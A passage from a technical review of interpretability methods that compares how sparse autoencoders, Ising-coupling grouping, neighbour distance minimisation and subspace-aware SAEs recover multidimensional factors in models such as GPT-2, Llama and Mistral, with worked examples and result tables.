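Whether similar directions are a good clue depends on how the SAE represents the factor. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs all of it. If the manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, there must be a set S* of at most k atoms such that

‖x − Σ_{i∈S*} f_i(x) d_i‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold

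Otherwise the atoms tile the manifold, each responding to only part of it. In one form of tiling, called shattering, a different atom responds in each part of the manifold. In the other, called dilution, several atoms respond at each point, and the set of active atoms changes gradually along the manifold.

| Regime | Atoms for the factor | Active at one point | Dependence between the atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
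| Capture | about k | all of them | positive |
| Shattering | many more than k | one or a few | negative |
| Dilution | many more than k | a changing, overlapping subset | mixed |

The SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B were in the dilution regime. As atoms were added to the reconstruction of a known manifold, the explained variance kept rising until there were many more atoms than the manifold has dimensions. When the manifold represented years, some atoms responded to the final digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade.

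Cosine similarity can miss such groups. An atom for years ending in 7 and an atom for the 1930s need not point in similar directions, even though both help represent the year. Under capture, two atoms that span a plane can even be at right angles, like two unrelated atoms.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between atoms, using three atoms each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Conditional co-activation (how often one atom is active when another is) and Ising couplings, explained below, separated the three groups most clearly. The cosine between atoms and the correlation between their activation strengths did not separate the groups.

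This test is small, with nine atoms and only nine pairs that belong together. The choice of atoms may also have made the cosine perform worse. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhalla and colleagues select a manifold's atoms one at a time, each time taking the one that best explains what the previous atoms don't. This favours atoms that point in different directions, so if they chose these nine the same way, similar atoms had little chance of appearing. The test also compares atoms pair by pair, so it does not rule out that chains of neighbouring atoms would have linked those that belong together, as in Mistral.

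### Ising couplings

Physicists use the Ising model to describe magnets as many small units that each point up or down and influence one another. Applied to an SAE, it gives atom i the state s_i = +1 if the atom is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of states is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The field h_i accounts for how often atom i is active in general. The coupling J_ij is zero exactly when atoms i and j are independent given the states of all the others. With the other atoms held fixed,

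4 J_ij = log [P(both active) · P(neither active) / (P(only i active) · P(only j active))]

Suppose among 1,000 such tokens, both atoms are active on 40, neither on 940, and each alone on 10. The ratio is 40 · 940 / (10 · 10) = 376, and its natural logarithm is about 5.93, so J_ij is 5.93/4, or about 1.48.

Conditioning on the other atoms removes indirect links. For example, atoms for "bank" and "shares" may often be active together only because both respond in financial texts. If a third atom for finance accounts for this, the coupling between the first two can be zero.

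Negative couplings can also show which atoms belong together. Atoms for Monday and Thursday, for example, are active together less often than chance would predict, which suggests that they represent values of the same factor. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group atoms by the absolute value of their coupling, |J_ij|, and then check that a few principal components account for most of the variation in each group.

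Fitting the model exactly would require summing over all 2^c patterns of c atoms. The method instead maximises a pseudo-likelihood, which predicts each atom's state from the states of all the others, and penalises unnecessary couplings. On an SAE with 32,768 atoms, which has about 537 million pairs, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that was not being looked for, which encodes how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text.

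The method loses information because it records only whether each atom is active, not how strongly. Atoms that respond to several factors can merge groups that should be separate, and the mixed signs in the dilution regime make groups harder to find. An SAE with a fixed number of active atoms also makes unrelated atoms compete to some extent, since each active atom leaves fewer places for the rest.

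Couplings also cannot distinguish two atoms of the same factor from atoms of two dependent factors. Jerpelea and Ananthram's grouping by partial correlation, the counterpart of couplings for continuous data, had this problem with correlated factors. Bhalla and colleagues themselves regard grouping atoms after training as a workaround until better autoencoders exist.

### Dividing the whole space

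Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimisation, does not use an SAE. It rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix R and splits the rotated coordinates into blocks, each a subspace perpendicular to the others. For every activation and every block, it measures the distance to the nearest other activation within that block. Training adjusts R to minimise the average of these distances.

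A small example shows why this can separate factors. Suppose one factor sets each point's horizontal position and another sets its vertical position, each factor has ten possible values, and the data contain each of the 100 combinations once. Every point then shares its horizontal position with nine others and its vertical position with another nine, so the nearest-neighbour distance along each axis is zero. After a rotation by an arbitrary angle, each new coordinate mixes the two factors and generally has 100 different values, so the distances are no longer zero.

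The same idea has a rough interpretation in terms of information. Small neighbour distances indicate low entropy, meaning that the points are concentrated in few places. The dependence among the blocks is

C = Σ_s H(block s) − H(all blocks together)

where H is entropy. A rotation does not change the last term, so lowering the entropy of the individual blocks also lowers their dependence on one another.

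The blocks start small and equal in size. When the mutual information between two blocks, relative to their combined dimension, exceeds a threshold, the algorithm merges them and continues training. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

This combines the two models. At most one feature is active at a time within a block, so each point's projection onto the block lies on one of several lines, as in the one-subspace model. The projections onto all the blocks add up to the whole activation. Clustering is therefore reasonable again, but only within a block. However, every block contributes to every activation, so there is no sparse support pattern, and the dimensions of the blocks must add up to the dimension of the space.

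In the toy network with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method found two six-dimensional blocks that matched the groups almost perfectly. It also found the right number of blocks for four groups in 12 dimensions. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 in 64, the result was close but imperfect because training sometimes got stuck with a block that mixed two groups.

### What the blocks contain in GPT-2

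Huang and Hahn tested the blocks in GPT-2 using pieces of information that earlier research had traced through the model, such as a year in a prompt. They replaced the contents of one block with those from a different prompt and measured how much the output changed. If a block corresponds to a factor, nearly all of the effect should come from that block. One prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where valid continuations are years after 32. Over 1,000 prompts of this kind, replacing one 64-dimensional block with its value for the year 1701 lowered the probability of a valid year by an average of 29.7 percentage points. Among the other twelve blocks, replacing one lowered it by 5.4 points, and replacing any of the rest lowered it by less than two.

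They summarised such results with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and 12/13, or 0.92, when one of thirteen blocks has the entire effect. Over five tests, each scored in three ways, the averages were:

| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE atoms | 0.56 |
| PCA (two versions) | 0.38 and 0.32 |
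| Random rotation | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. They chose their best setting using these same tests, which inflates the 0.71 somewhat. But 22 of the 24 settings they tried scored higher than the clusters of SAE atoms, so the advantage does not depend on that choice. The method did less well on two pieces of information at layer 8, where the effects were spread over more blocks.

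Searching for other activations with similar contents in a given block also gave interpretable results. For one occurrence of the word "a", separate blocks of the same activation contained the current word, the previous word ("under"), the position in the text (around 118) and the topic (licences and permission). This is close to the sum model, although the factors are broad. The chosen setting produced only 11 to 13 blocks at the four layers tested, and it could not have found blocks with fewer than 32 dimensions because the initial blocks were that size.

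### When the factor subspaces are not perpendicular

Let factor A contribute along (1, 0) and factor B along (0.6, 0.8), with amounts a and b. The activation is

x = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b)

The second coordinate contains only B, but the first contains A plus part of B. Another rotation can isolate A, but it mixes A into B's coordinate, and no rotation isolates both. Huang and Hahn's algorithm would have to leave this leakage in place or merge the two coordinates into one block.

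Under superposition, the factor subspaces have more dimensions in total than the whole space, so dividing the space into perpendicular blocks cannot give every factor its own subspace.

The group subspaces overlapped in some of Huang and Hahn's toy networks. When two groups were each inactive 75% of the time, their subspaces were not fully perpendicular, because the groups seldom interfered with each other. When four groups had to fit into ten dimensions instead of twelve, two of them shared directions. Of these networks, Huang and Hahn applied their method only to those with clearly perpendicular groups, so they did not measure how badly it fails on the others. They mention the assumption of perpendicular subspaces as one possible reason some small blocks in GPT-2 had no clear interpretation.

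### Why single directions multiply

Researchers can try to train an SAE so that it doesn't break factors into pieces, instead of repairing the damage afterwards. Dalili and Mahdavi give two arguments for why SAEs break factors up.

The number of atoms needed to cover a factor depends on how many can be active at once. Consider a circle of radius t centered on the origin, with only one active atom allowed per point. The line through an atom reconstructs every point within an angle θ of the line to an error of at most ε, where sin θ = ε/t. For an error of 10% of the radius, θ is 5.7 degrees and each line covers about 23 degrees of the circle, counting both ends, so 16 lines are enough. An error of 1% requires 158 lines. An SAE would need about twice as many atoms because its coefficients cannot be negative. If two atoms can be active at once and coefficients can have either sign, two atoms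 reconstruct the whole circle exactly.

In general, for a factor with d dimensions and at most k active atoms, where k is less than d, the number of atoms N satisfies

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

for some constant C. With d = 3 and k = 1, reducing the error tenfold requires on the order of a hundred times as many atoms.

The bound assumes that the factor's contributions fill a whole patch of directions in its subspace. The seven weekdays occupy only seven separate positions, which seven atoms could reconstruct exactly. The bound also assumes that the SAE uses fewer active atoms for the factor than the factor has dimensions. An SAE with 64 active atoms could easily use two for a circle, so the bound alone cannot explain why it doesn't.

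The other argument concerns the penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which many SAEs use to encourage sparsity. A point halfway between two perpendicular atoms of length one, at distance t from the origin, needs two coefficients of t/√2, for a total of 1.41t. With a third atom pointing at it, the point needs one coefficient, t. The third atom doesn't let the dictionary represent anything new, but it lowers the penalty for this point. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, when the penalty is not too strong, adding any such in-between direction lowers the best achievable loss for a factor whose contributions are spread evenly over a sphere. Engels and colleagues had seen the effect on a single circle, where the sparsity part of the loss fell from 1.93 with two atoms to about 1.27 with ten.

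That proof does not apply to SAEs that keep only the k largest coefficients, but these SAEs also split factors when k is small. In synthetic data with 16-dimensional factors, halving k, the number of active atoms, from 64 to 32 raised the number of atoms that shared most of a factor from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional factors, the number of atoms sharing most of a factor stayed near eight.

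### Training with groups

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE has groups of directions as its units and keeps the s groups with the longest codes, much like a BSF. It adds a penalty on the size of each group's reconstruction map:

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k ‖D_k E_k‖_*

E_k and D_k are the encoder and decoder of group k, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The penalty discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. In a synthetic test, it lowered the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional factors from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above one. Groups matched to eight-dimensional factors stayed at 7.9.

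For a single factor spread evenly over a sphere, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution puts the whole factor in one group, as long as the penalty is small enough and the group has enough dimensions. When several factors are active, they rely on the earlier requirement that the largest cosine μ between directions in different factor subspaces be below 1/(2s−1). Solved for the number of active factors s, this is

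s < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

If μ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 10.5, so up to ten factors may be active.

Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 model keeps 20 groups, which would require μ to be below 1/39, or about 0.026. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, so the condition would fail even for random subspaces. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and it applies to a search algorithm with a known dictionary and noiseless data. Dalili and Mahdavi do not extend it to their trained encoder.

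They compared the subspace-aware SAE with three kinds of ordinary SAE on GPT-2. All had 24,576 directions and about 120 active coefficients per token, which the subspace-aware SAE arranges in 20 groups of six. The table shows the best ordinary SAE for each measure.

| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters of words | 8.7% | 21.4% |
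| Absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting activity from a description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the units that normally represent a feature are weak or inactive and other units represent it instead, so lower scores are better. The two absorption rows use different scores, so their values are not comparable. The concept families are sets such as weekdays, countries and colours. To identify the member, a linear classifier used one group or up to six atoms to predict, for example, which weekday a token was.

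The first row shows how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstructions replace its activations, on a scale from 0% for activations set to zero to 100% for the originals. The subspace-aware SAE loses 1.3%, three to four times as much as the ordinary SAEs, which lose 0.3–0.4%. But it has much less freedom in what it selects. Choosing 20 of 4,096 groups takes about 180 bits, while an ordinary SAE's choice of 120 of 24,576 atoms takes about 1,090.

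The groups affect the result. With groups of two dimensions instead of six, absorption for concept families rose to 43.4%, almost as high as for the best ordinary SAE.

A group still does not necessarily represent one factor. In GPT-2, a single group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. In Mistral 7B, months did not fit entirely into one group. Among the eight groups that Dalili and Mahdavi selected for their response to month names, two accounted for 67% of the activity. Activity was much less concentrated in the ordinary SAE, where the 12 main atoms out of 77 accounted for 28%. A low description score may also result from a group holding several related things, since one sentence has to cover them all.

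### Checking that a part is real

**Held-out reconstruction.** A part should help describe activations that were not used to find it. Researchers can measure the error of the whole sum on new text, but not the error of one part, because nobody knows a factor's true contribution in a real model. They can test a single part more directly by using it alone to predict a known property. The family-member test above does this on held-out examples, and a weekday group would fail it if it showed only that a word was a weekday and not which one. Good reconstruction alone is weak evidence, since SAEs in the dilution regime also reconstruct well.

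A factor subspace should also keep its meaning when the sentence changes. Engels and colleagues used general text to find their weekday plane in Mistral 7B. When they projected activations from prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" onto this plane, the days again formed a circle. Huang and Hahn report that most of GPT-2's blocks kept the same role across inputs, but the role of some varied with context.

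Another way to check stability is to retrain the SAE. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs trained on the same layer. The atoms matched poorly, but the SAEs arranged the points on a given manifold in much the same way. Someone who compared only the atoms would wrongly conclude that the SAEs had found different factors.

An intervention tests whether changing a part changes the model's behaviour in the way its interpretation predicts. Engels and colleagues moved the weekday to a new position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts, so that no other copy of the day could influence the answer. At layer 8, this shifted the model's preference towards the new answer by 2.01 logits (the scores from which the model computes its probabilities) with the plane from the SAE, and by 2.58 with a plane fitted to the arithmetic prompts themselves.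 The SAE plane, which was found without reference to the task, was more robust. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, it still produced a shift of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

A model can contain a recovered part without using it in a particular task. GPT-2 has a weekday circle too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B.

Interventions also need controls, since a large enough change to any activation can disrupt the output. Dalili and Mahdavi repeated their month test with vectors from other groups and with random vectors of the same length. The probability of a month name never rose above 8.3%, far less than with vectors from the month group.

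Huang and Hahn also looked for two parts of the same activation with different functions. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that first state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for the field again. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or answer "Physics" from memory, and it copied about 60% of the time. When they replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional block with those from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model has no memories, the model always copied. Replacing the same block's contents with those from a prompt that disrupted only copying did not change how often the model answered from memory. A different block, with 64 dimensions, affected copying but not memory. With the simpler ways of dividing the space, blocks that affected either copying or memory usually affected both.
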